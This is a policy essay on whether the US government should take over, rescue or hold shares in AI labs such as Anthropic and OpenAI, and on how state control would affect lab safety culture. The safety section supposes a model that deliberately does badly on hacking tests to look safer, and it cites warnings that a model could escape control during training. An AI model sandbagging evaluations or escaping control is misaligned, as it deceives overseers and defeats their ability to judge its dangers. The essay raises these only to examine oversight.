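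Anthropic made a small operating profit in the same quarter, The Next Web reported, but it has to keep paying for the computing power it has ordered. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had roughly $895 billion in spending commitments. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026).

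Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the payments due within twelve months would take all of it, leaving nothing for salaries. Revenue had grown by 46 percent since the previous quarter, so Anthropic could well meet the payments easily. But it would struggle to get through a year without growth unless it could raise more money or renegotiate.

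The $895.4 billion total for Anthropic's commitments is a poor measure of what the company would owe in a crisis. About $213.8 billion of it carries conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining commitments, roughly $682 billion, are harder to escape. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

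Most of these commitments are also promises to buy services later, and bankruptcy law lets a company abandon contracts that neither side has finished performing. The supplier can claim damages, but usually has to share the remaining money with other creditors. A government that bought Anthropic's shares outside bankruptcy would get a company that still owed every payment. If it instead bought the model weights and other assets through bankruptcy, as in the General Motors rescue, it could leave most of the contracts behind.

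### Whether a lab's failure would spread

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, by the advocacy group New Consensus, argues that the failure of AI companies could spread losses to ordinary banks and cause a general financial crisis. AI companies borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money and face lighter rules than banks. These funds borrow from banks and may be unable to repay them if AI companies default. Many of the loans are secured on AI chips, so lenders would try to sell chips at the same time, which would push down chip prices and reduce the value of other borrowers' collateral.

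Whether this happens depends largely on why the lab fails. Suppose Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI and Google. Other labs would want its computing capacity, so the suppliers could rent it to them. Anthropic is due to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total. If they could rent that capacity to others at 60 percent of the agreed price, they would lose about $110 billion over several years. They could absorb that loss, because together they earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

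Some lenders are also protected. Broadcom's guarantee would move most of the loss on Anthropic's leased chips from the lenders to Broadcom, and the lenders could sell the chips to recover some of the rest.

If demand for AI in general collapsed, suppliers would have no new tenants, and data-centre builders with large debts could fail along with the labs. Losses would also reach far more shareholders. New Consensus points out that five companies made up 30 percent of the S&P 500 in 2025. It also expects a crash to speed up the displacement of workers as employers cut costs, which fits Goldman Sachs's finding that companies postpone replacing workers until a recession.

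Buying a lab would be an indirect way to stop such a crisis. AIG's rescue protected banks because AIG owed them money that was due immediately. To protect data-centre lenders in the same way, the government would have to keep making the lab's payments for computing power that few customers wanted. It could support the banks directly for less money and let them bear part of their losses on AI.

### The proposal to turn failed labs into national laboratories

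The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to take over failed labs for a different reason. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that a company can be useful to the public without being profitable. Models are expensive to train and out of date within months, rivals sell similar ones, and Chinese and open competitors a few months behind give theirs away. If investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic for these reasons, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to split the companies into two parts.

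The first would develop models and products, much like a national laboratory. It would use only properly licensed training data, take no money from advertisers and aim for useful tools instead of artificial general intelligence. The second would run the computing capacity like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries.

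New Consensus proposes a similar conversion, in which the government would pay only for physical assets and proven intellectual property, and levies on the industry would cover the cost. The low price is workable in a bankruptcy, where the assets are for sale anyway. The levies are more doubtful, because the companies that had to pay them would be short of money after a crash. The Treasury would probably have to pay first and collect the levies later.

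#### Selling the assets instead

If only one lab failed, a competitor would probably want its weights, data and researchers, and a bankruptcy court could arrange a sale without any public money. New Consensus worries that the assets would go to foreign adversaries or domestic monopolists. The government can already block foreign purchases that threaten national security. A sale to a monopolist is the more serious worry, since Google or Microsoft might be the highest bidder. Antitrust officials could oppose such a sale. The government could also bid against these companies, and would at least learn what private buyers thought the assets were worth.

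In an industry-wide crash, there might be no private bidders. General Motors had none in 2009, when credit markets had frozen, and the judge approved its sale to a government-backed company because the only alternative was liquidation. Even if no bidder appeared at first, officials could lend a lab enough to keep serving its customers for a few months while it looked for a buyer. Public ownership makes more sense if that search fails.

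#### Rewarding risky bets

A company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Suppose a lab is considering a computing contract that has an equal chance of gaining $100 billion or losing $150 billion. On average, the contract loses $25 billion. But if the lab's owners have only $30 billion to lose, they gain $35 billion on average, because suppliers and lenders bear the other $120 billion if the contract fails. Normally those creditors would refuse the deal or demand a deposit, but they have little reason to do so if they expect the government to repay them.

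Investors lent cheaply to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for decades because they assumed the government would stand behind the companies, and in 2008 it did. In November 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI's finance chief had suggested a government guarantee for AI financing, though she later modified her comments. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that labs may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance, since they are struggling to make a profit.

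Schneier and Sanders would deny investors and executives a windfall, but their proposal doesn't settle what happens to the cloud companies and lenders. Those creditors decide how much a lab can risk, so a rescue that paid them in full would encourage more reckless contracts even if shareholders lost everything. The New Consensus rule is better on this point because the government would pay only for assets, and creditors would have to accept their share of what those assets were worth.

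#### Whether a failed lab is worth having

The most damaging objection to a takeover comes from Schneier and Sanders's own account of why the labs might fail. If a model is obsolete within months and free alternatives are nearly as good, taxpayers would be buying something the public could soon get for nothing. Schneier and Sanders reply that the labs' products do a lot of good and that their talented staff keep producing innovations. The staff are probably the better reason for a takeover, since customers can switch to other products.

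Civil-service pay could drive AI researchers away from a nationalized lab. It tops out at around $200,000 a year for most federal employees, while Meta has offered leading researchers tens of millions. Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so most of the scientists there aren't civil servants and can earn more. A nationalized AI lab could avoid these limits in the same way. It still couldn't match the pay at a wealthy private competitor, but it might not need to if the crash had ruined most private labs.

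It would also need a large budget. OpenAI had an operating loss of $21.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Covering a full year of losses at that rate would take more than a fifth of the roughly $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on research and development. A public lab could spend less if it didn't try to build the most powerful model, as they recommend. They cite public labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which have built useful models on modest budgets, though none has built a frontier model. The government could start such a lab without taking over OpenAI, and hire any OpenAI researchers who wanted to join.

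Taking over a failed lab is easier to justify when the government depends on a model it can't replace. An intelligence agency might have built its systems around one, as the National Security Agency reportedly has with Mythos. Free models would be a poor substitute if they were worse at finding software flaws, and the government wouldn't want a bankruptcy court to sell the weights to the highest bidder. But the government could meet that need by buying only that model's weights and contracting for enough staff and computing power to run it.

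## Public shareholdings in AI companies

The public could also own part of a lab that is still solvent, and most proposals in 2026 were of this kind. Shares can carry a claim on profits without votes, or votes without a claim on profits, and Anthropic has issued both kinds. Its Class N stock, issued mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, has the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but normally no vote. Its seven founders jointly own a single Class F share that earns nothing but carries 50.1 percent of the voting power in most votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

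Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both profits and votes. OpenAI's offer and President Trump's remarks have been mostly about the money.

### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. If it survived a constitutional challenge, it would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, which they could pay only in newly issued shares. The tax would leave the government with 50 percent of every class of a company's stock. A company would have to issue the shares even if its charter forbade it.

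The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. These would include OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. A company would owe nothing until its receipts passed $200 million, when it would owe half its stock, so some companies would have a strong reason to keep their receipts below that level.

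Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. Google, for example, would have to separate Google DeepMind from its advertising business. Such splits usually take large companies a year or more. If Google missed the deadline, the tax would still be due, even though the AI company it applies to would not exist yet.

The government's share would stay at 50 percent, because a company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares. It is then worth $110 billion, and the fund's half grows from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, so the old private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. This would hurt labs that still depend on investors, and it would make a private rescue harder in a crash.

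A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. Some seats would be for people with experience in labour, fund management, AI, privacy or public safety. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years. They couldn't own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years.

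The commission would vote the fund's shares and put representatives on company boards. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would let the commission's representatives pursue these goals even when this cost the other shareholders money, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. Sanders said the representatives could work to stop decisions that might lead to widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

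The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the bill as still in committee. Like S. 2938, it will lapse on 3 January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it once Democrats control both chambers, but Trump could veto it.

### How much the fund could pay

Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated that the payments would start at more than $1,000 per person. This is consistent with the size of the fund, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. Paying out the full amount would leave nothing for health care or housing.

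The table shows how the payment would change with the value of the shares. The bill uses the average of the fund's month-end values, which would soften a sudden fall in the first year.

| Share values | Average value of the fund | 5 percent payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,020 |
| Halve in the middle of the year | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | About $770 |
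| Stay halved for a full year | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | About $510 |
| Double for a full year | $14 trillion | $700 billion | About $2,050 |

If AI put people out of work by succeeding, share prices might rise, and the payments with them. But in a financial collapse, the payments would fall just as people lost their jobs. Payments from Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, have been even less steady. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

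Sanders's office says the companies would bear any loss in their value and the federal government would not. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. A family of four that had come to rely on about $4,080 a year would still lose half of it.

Raising the cash would be harder than the estimate suggests. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. The other shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so companies would have to pay out twice what the fund needed. At its first-day value of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would have to pay $87.5 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue of about $68 billion.

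Half-stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would together be worth about $1.3 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers and cloud businesses, which earn much more. Even so, The Nation's estimate of tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends looks more realistic for now. Dividends of $50 billion a year would come to about $150 per person.

Congress could give displaced workers more by paying only them, which the bill would allow. If 16 million people had lost their jobs, each would get about $22,000 from $350 billion, or about $11,000 from $175 billion. But everyone else would then lose their payment and have less reason to support the fund.

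### Smaller stakes and the talks with Trump

OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April. In early June Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies, but couldn't support 50 percent. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* that Sanders's team insisted on that figure because it would give the public power over decisions.

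The 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the government in July would give people very little. It was worth about $42.6 billion, so a payout of 5 percent a year would come to about $6 per person. Handing out the shares themselves would give each person about $125 worth. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that the talks were at a very early stage and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. One idea was to put the shares into Trump accounts, which are government investment accounts for children.

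In June, Trump said he would soon meet 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". On 28 September, he told TIME that he wouldn't nationalize the labs. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The next day, he had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies, and the announced result was the voluntary safety commitment, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. No deal on shares appears to have followed by early December.

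In July, Reuters quoted a source who said Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company (as cited in PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). But Anthropic has supported the general idea of national funds with stakes in AI. Dario Amodei has suggested that taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

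In October Anthropic set up its own fund, described in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), and committed 5 percent of its shares, worth more than $80 billion at the first-day price. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Possible uses include direct payments to particular groups and help for workers displaced by AI. The commitment is worth about twice OpenAI's reported offer, but it isn't public ownership, because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, the fund's shares have no votes, and the company decides who gets the money.

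### The government as Intel's shareholder

The government's deal with Intel is the closest precedent for a deal with the labs. The Biden administration had promised the chipmaker grants for building factories. In August 2025, Trump's Commerce Department demanded shares in return, as Wilkins and Tucker (2026) recount in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. The government got about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had already expected to receive as grants.

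A government that promises to be a passive shareholder can still use the terms of the deal to influence the company. The US government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it received a warrant to buy up to another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel's shares now trade far above $20, so giving up majority ownership of that business would be expensive for the other shareholders.

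The US government can also put pressure on a company without owning shares in it. About two weeks before the government's deal to take a stake in Intel, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met Trump, agreed to the stake and kept his job. Trump's power over Intel came from his office, so a lab that refused to sell shares to the government would still be exposed to it.

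Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, although Axios notes that chip stocks in general had risen too. Trump has put the government's gain on its Intel stake at about $60 billion. However, the public receives no cash from that gain until the government sells shares or Intel pays a dividend.

The government's gain on its Intel shares also helps explain Trump's interest in the labs. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* points out that a government with shares in AI companies would have a financial reason to help them grow. If the labs grew by selling software that replaces workers, the government would profit from job losses while also being responsible for helping the people who lost their jobs.

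### What half of Anthropic would control

A government could buy half of Anthropic's ordinary shares and still lose every vote, whereas an owner of half the shares at most companies can block almost anything. The table covers four of Anthropic's five classes of stock. Its last column shows what the government would gain from owning half of each class, assuming that shares within a class carry equal votes.

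| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes | Half of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | At most 49.9 percent of most votes | At most 24.95 percent |
| F | A company that the founders own | No | 50.1 percent of most votes | 25.05 percent |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board | A veto over the trust's choices |
| N | Business partners and Anthropic's own fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires them | None |

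The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees that currently includes former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The founders choose the rest through their Class F share, which can outvote all the Class A shares combined. A government with only Class A stock therefore could not elect any director against the founders' wishes.

The founders could lose this control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in their joint company. In either case, a government with half the Class A shares would have much more influence, although the trust would still choose most of the board.

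The Sanders bill would avoid much of this problem by taking half of every class of shares. Anthropic would have to create a second Class F share and a second Class T share for the fund. The fund would then have exactly 50 percent of the voting power in most votes, with 25.05 percent from Class F and 24.95 percent from Class A. It could block any proposal, and it could pass one with the support of a few private shareholders.

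The board would be harder to control. The trust and the fund would each hold one Class T share, so neither could choose the majority of directors alone, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law normally keeps directors in office until shareholders elect their successors. A deadlock would therefore favour the directors the trust had already chosen.

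In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had promised the government equal representation on every board. His bill provides only for the seats that the fund's shares entitle it to, which at Anthropic might be fewer than half. Even half might not be enough. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the company went public, its charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote. If that rule still applies, Amodei could decide the vote when the board is evenly split.

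### Whether public shares would protect workers

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker think the public should have a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticize Trump for making his deals with little public discussion, but not for wanting the government to own shares. They point out that other countries have long held stakes in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault, and say these stakes limit how many jobs move abroad.

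Volkswagen's record gives their argument some support. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20 percent of the company's votes, and workers' representatives fill half the seats on its supervisory board. In December 2024 Volkswagen agreed with its unions to cut more than 35,000 German jobs by 2030 without immediately closing any factories. Public ownership may have helped soften the cuts, although the unions were also powerful.

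A lab is different because most of the jobs at risk are at its customers, where the fund would have no votes. To protect an accountant at an insurance company, the commission would have to make labs sell less of the software that could replace her. If Anthropic alone held back, the insurer could buy from OpenAI.

The commission couldn't easily make both labs hold back sales, because the bill forbids it from using its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. Doing so would also reduce the profits that pay for the public's dividends. The fund is therefore better suited to compensating people for job losses than to preventing them.

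American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the ban on coordination is unlikely to work, because the fund's representatives at every company would have the same goals. The think tank goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since large index funds own shares in many competing companies. But index funds don't usually put their own people on those companies' boards, so the think tank has good reason to worry that the fund would make rivals behave alike.

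American Action Forum also expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts and keep out new competitors. Other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation. Trump's demand for Tan's resignation makes that fear believable, although a president would find it harder to direct the commission's members than his own Commerce Department.

The writer Mike Masnick is more suspicious of Trump's motives. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he describes the proposed stakes as "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". In his view, OpenAI would be paying the government to leave it alone. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic similarly told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Masnick also asks how the public would ever receive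 the money, and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

The timing fits this suspicion, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. But OpenAI had proposed a public fund in April, before Trump's June order on reviewing new models. Altman also wanted the other leading labs to hand over similar stakes, so OpenAI would have gained no advantage over them. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, according to PYMNTS, even though Anthropic had reportedly not discussed a stake.

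## Safety work inside a lab under government control

A government that runs a lab becomes responsible for its safety work, which it could leave alone if it owned only 5 percent of the lab. How well that work goes then depends largely on the lab's safety culture, meaning the habits and incentives that determine whether staff report dangers and whether managers act on the reports.

### Five parts of safety culture

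Suppose a researcher finds that a new model deliberately does badly on tests of its hacking ability, which makes it look safer than it is. Five things help decide whether her finding delays the model's release:

- **Freedom to report:** she can tell managers, and outsiders if necessary, without losing her job.
- **Authority to delay:** someone who hears the warning has the power to stop the release.
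- **Time and computing power:** the safety team can run more tests to find out how serious the problem is.
- **Expertise:** the lab employs people who can interpret the results.
- **Deadlines:** no launch date or funding round makes a delay unthinkable.

A takeover could improve some conditions for safety work and damage others. For example, officials might triple the computing power for safety research but leave staff too frightened to report what they find.

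### Private labs in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had public disputes over safety in autumn 2026. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

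The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is correct, colleagues who can't tell what the company allows may decide to say less. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared this was already happening.

Others left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. A few resignations are weak evidence of what most staff think, because contented employees rarely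 speak publicly about their decision to stay.

Anthropic has also weakened its promises to delay. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) pointed out that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy already let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead.

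### How state control could help

A lab that delays a model for safety can lose customers to a lab that doesn't. If the government controlled every American lab, it could set one danger threshold at which all of them had to stop. Taking over a single lab wouldn't achieve this, since the others would keep competing with it. A national project would still be racing China. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed that project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

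The government could also improve security, which matters for safety because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of security for labs. A lab at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that no company had reached that level in 2024. Belfield argues that a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies could be safer and more secure than a project run by big technology companies or by one country. No such partnership exists to test this claim, and it gives little support to a takeover by the US government alone.

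A government can also keep funding a lab after investors have lost interest, because it can borrow. This would matter most in a financial collapse. American railways that ran short of money in the 1960s spent less on their track, and derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply, according to research by Ian Savage that the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) summarizes. A failing lab might cut its safety team early because the team brings in no revenue. A government that funded the lab could keep the team together.

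### How state control could do harm

Coxon could resign and explain why in public, but in a classified project, telling a journalist about a dangerous model might be a crime. Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the law would cover many warnings about AI, because experts disagree so much about how likely the dangers are. Secrecy would also stop outside researchers from finding mistakes in the lab's tests, and security clearances could exclude foreign staff who understand the models.

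Officials might order a lab to remove limits on its models. When the Pentagon demanded looser terms for Claude, Anthropic could refuse and sue, but the managers of a government-run lab would answer to the people giving the order. If safety researchers resigned over the order, the lab would lose the staff best able to judge whether the altered model was dangerous.

Political deadlines could replace commercial ones. A president might want a model deployed before an election or a budget vote, and those dates are harder to move than a product launch.

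### Pressure from a jobs crisis

Mass unemployment could push officials to sell AI services quickly to pay for relief, or to hold the services back to protect jobs.

| Part of safety culture | If officials want revenue | If officials want to protect jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to report | Staff hesitate to raise problems that could cut relief payments | Officials welcome warnings, including weak ones that justify a delay |
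| Authority to delay | Every week of delay has a visible cost | Officials readily delay sales, but may not delay training |
| Time and computing power | Paying customers come first | Unsold capacity is free for tests, if someone pays for it |
| Expertise | Managers move safety staff to product work | Ambitious researchers may leave a lab that releases little |
| Deadlines | Budgets and elections set the dates | Pressure is low until foreign models catch up |

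Officials could easily calculate the cost of a delay. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a month without sales would cost about $5.7 billion. Holding back one new model would cost much less, because customers could keep using the old one. But officials who had promised the money to unemployed people would face the same kind of pressure as those at Centralia, who could have stopped work in a dangerous mine but had taken it over to keep coal moving.

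Slow deployment looks better for safety, but it would not address some of the worst dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could escape human control during training, or speed up AI research inside the lab until people could no longer supervise the research. A ban on selling the model to accounting firms would prevent neither. Officials might also describe a delay meant to save jobs as a safety measure. If they exaggerated the danger to justify it, staff and the public would have less reason to believe later warnings.

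### Nuclear reactors and British railways

Researchers have tested whether private owners neglect safety, mostly by studying industries that governments privatized or deregulated. Price-regulated utilities in the United States sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, mostly around 2000. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, so critics feared they would save money on safety.

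Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at those that stayed with regulated utilities. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Earlier research had found that generation at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Hausman argues that owners worked harder to avoid shutdowns because a running reactor was so profitable, whereas regulated utilities could pass many of their costs on to customers.

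The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The benefit is therefore disputed, but neither side found that the new owners made reactors less safe.

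Britain's railways offer a test that starts from public ownership. From 1994 the government split British Rail into about 100 organizations and privatized them. Accidents had been falling for decades, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have favored the private companies. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) therefore projected British Rail's downward trend forward and compared the private railway's accident record with that projection.

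| Accidents in the nine or ten years after privatization | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal, including on metros | 1,146 | 915 |

The first and last differences are unlikely to be due to chance. However, collisions and derailments killed 59 people, when the trend implied about 40. A single crash at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31 of them. With so few fatal crashes, chance could easily explain the excess.

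Private ownership may not explain the lower numbers, because safety regulation grew at the same time. According to the OECD, the railway inspectorate had about 35 staff through most of the 1980s, about 70 just before privatization and 200 by March 2006. Hausman thinks her result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down a dangerous plant, and warns that it may not hold for an owner about to close a plant.

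Neither case directly tests a takeover of a lab. Both concern companies moving towards the market, and the effects may not reverse when a government takes control. Most of the American reactors already had private shareholders before the sales, so that study is mainly about prices and competition. Inspectors of reactors and railways had long experience of what goes wrong, while AI researchers are still working out which tests reveal a dangerous model. An accident usually stops a reactor from earning money, but a lab may keep earning from a model with a hidden flaw. Hausman could count fires and malfunctions but not the risk of a catastrophe, which is the main fear about frontier AI.

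The studies weaken the assumption that public control is safer because it removes the profit motive, but there are too few others to settle the question. One review that the OECD describes began with 13,532 potentially relevant papers on privatization and health or safety, and found only 11 good enough to use. It found no robust evidence that privatization increased injuries.

Research on the speed of change may apply more directly to labs. A University of Wisconsin–Madison group working for the US nuclear regulator examined deregulation in American aviation and railways and in British nuclear power. It found no widespread safety lapses but warned that rapid change could cause problems during the transition, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. An emergency takeover would replace managers and reporting lines within days, possibly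 while the lab was training a new model.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA resembles a government-run lab more closely than a railway does, because it is a public agency that develops risky technology under political scrutiny. Its space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket failed.

The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch was forecast to be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The company recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53 degrees, but its managers reversed the recommendation that night over the engineers' objections. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told the center's director about the engineers' concerns but chose not to tell the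 senior officials responsible for the launch. Those officials also didn't know that NASA's booster manager had waived a launch restriction over the boosters' seals six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

The engineers reported the danger, but their warning never reached the people with authority to delay the launch. NASA's safety staff could have passed it on, but nobody invited them to the teleconference about the seals, as the Presidential Commission noted in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program".

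NASA had no shareholders, but it was under heavy pressure to launch. It had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. The Presidential Commission found that NASA wanted to prove the shuttle was routine and economical, and that it had promised launch dates to paying customers. There was also some profit motive, since Thiokol was a private company and NASA was its customer. A government lab that sold AI services and relied on contractors could face similar pressures.

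Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) wrote that NASA's management practices "were as much a cause of the accident as the foam", as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity. NASA was again under schedule pressure and again had a silent safety programme. The board traced the failure partly to years of tight budgets and shifting priorities. According to Warwick, it recommended an independent engineering authority because it had no confidence that vigilance after an accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

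Two disasters are too few to show that public programmes are more dangerous than private ones. Evans makes a similar point about Ladbroke Grove, which might not have happened under British Rail: people know which accidents occurred, but not which ones a different organization would have had or prevented. The NASA inquiries are more useful for showing where a warning can get stuck.

### Safety rules for a single government project

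Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules for a project in which the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether that would be wise and says little about the concentration of power. Several of her seven proposals would address what went wrong at NASA.

Staff could take a safety disagreement to a panel of experts, preferably from outside their chain of command. A representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous, and they could appeal. This process is modeled on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people review each case. News of a dangerous capability would go to the project's board, senior officials, internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team, so one manager in Reinartz's position couldn't block it. Hastings-Woodhouse would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe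 less likely, even if they couldn't prove a specific danger.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. They would have to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota similarly lets factory workers stop a production line. A mistaken or malicious employee could abuse the power, but a false alarm would usually waste only a few hours of computing. That seems better than waiting for a manager who has a deadline to meet.

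A civilian board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, would decide whether work on a model could continue at four points: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model inside the lab, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. If the board had five members and approval required two-thirds of the votes, any two members could block it. Because these checks cover work inside the lab, they would still apply if the government restricted sales to protect jobs.

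Finding members for such a board would be hard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a long record of AI research wouldn't by itself qualify someone. She suggests recruiting from METR and similar groups, but the project's own safety teams would want the same people.

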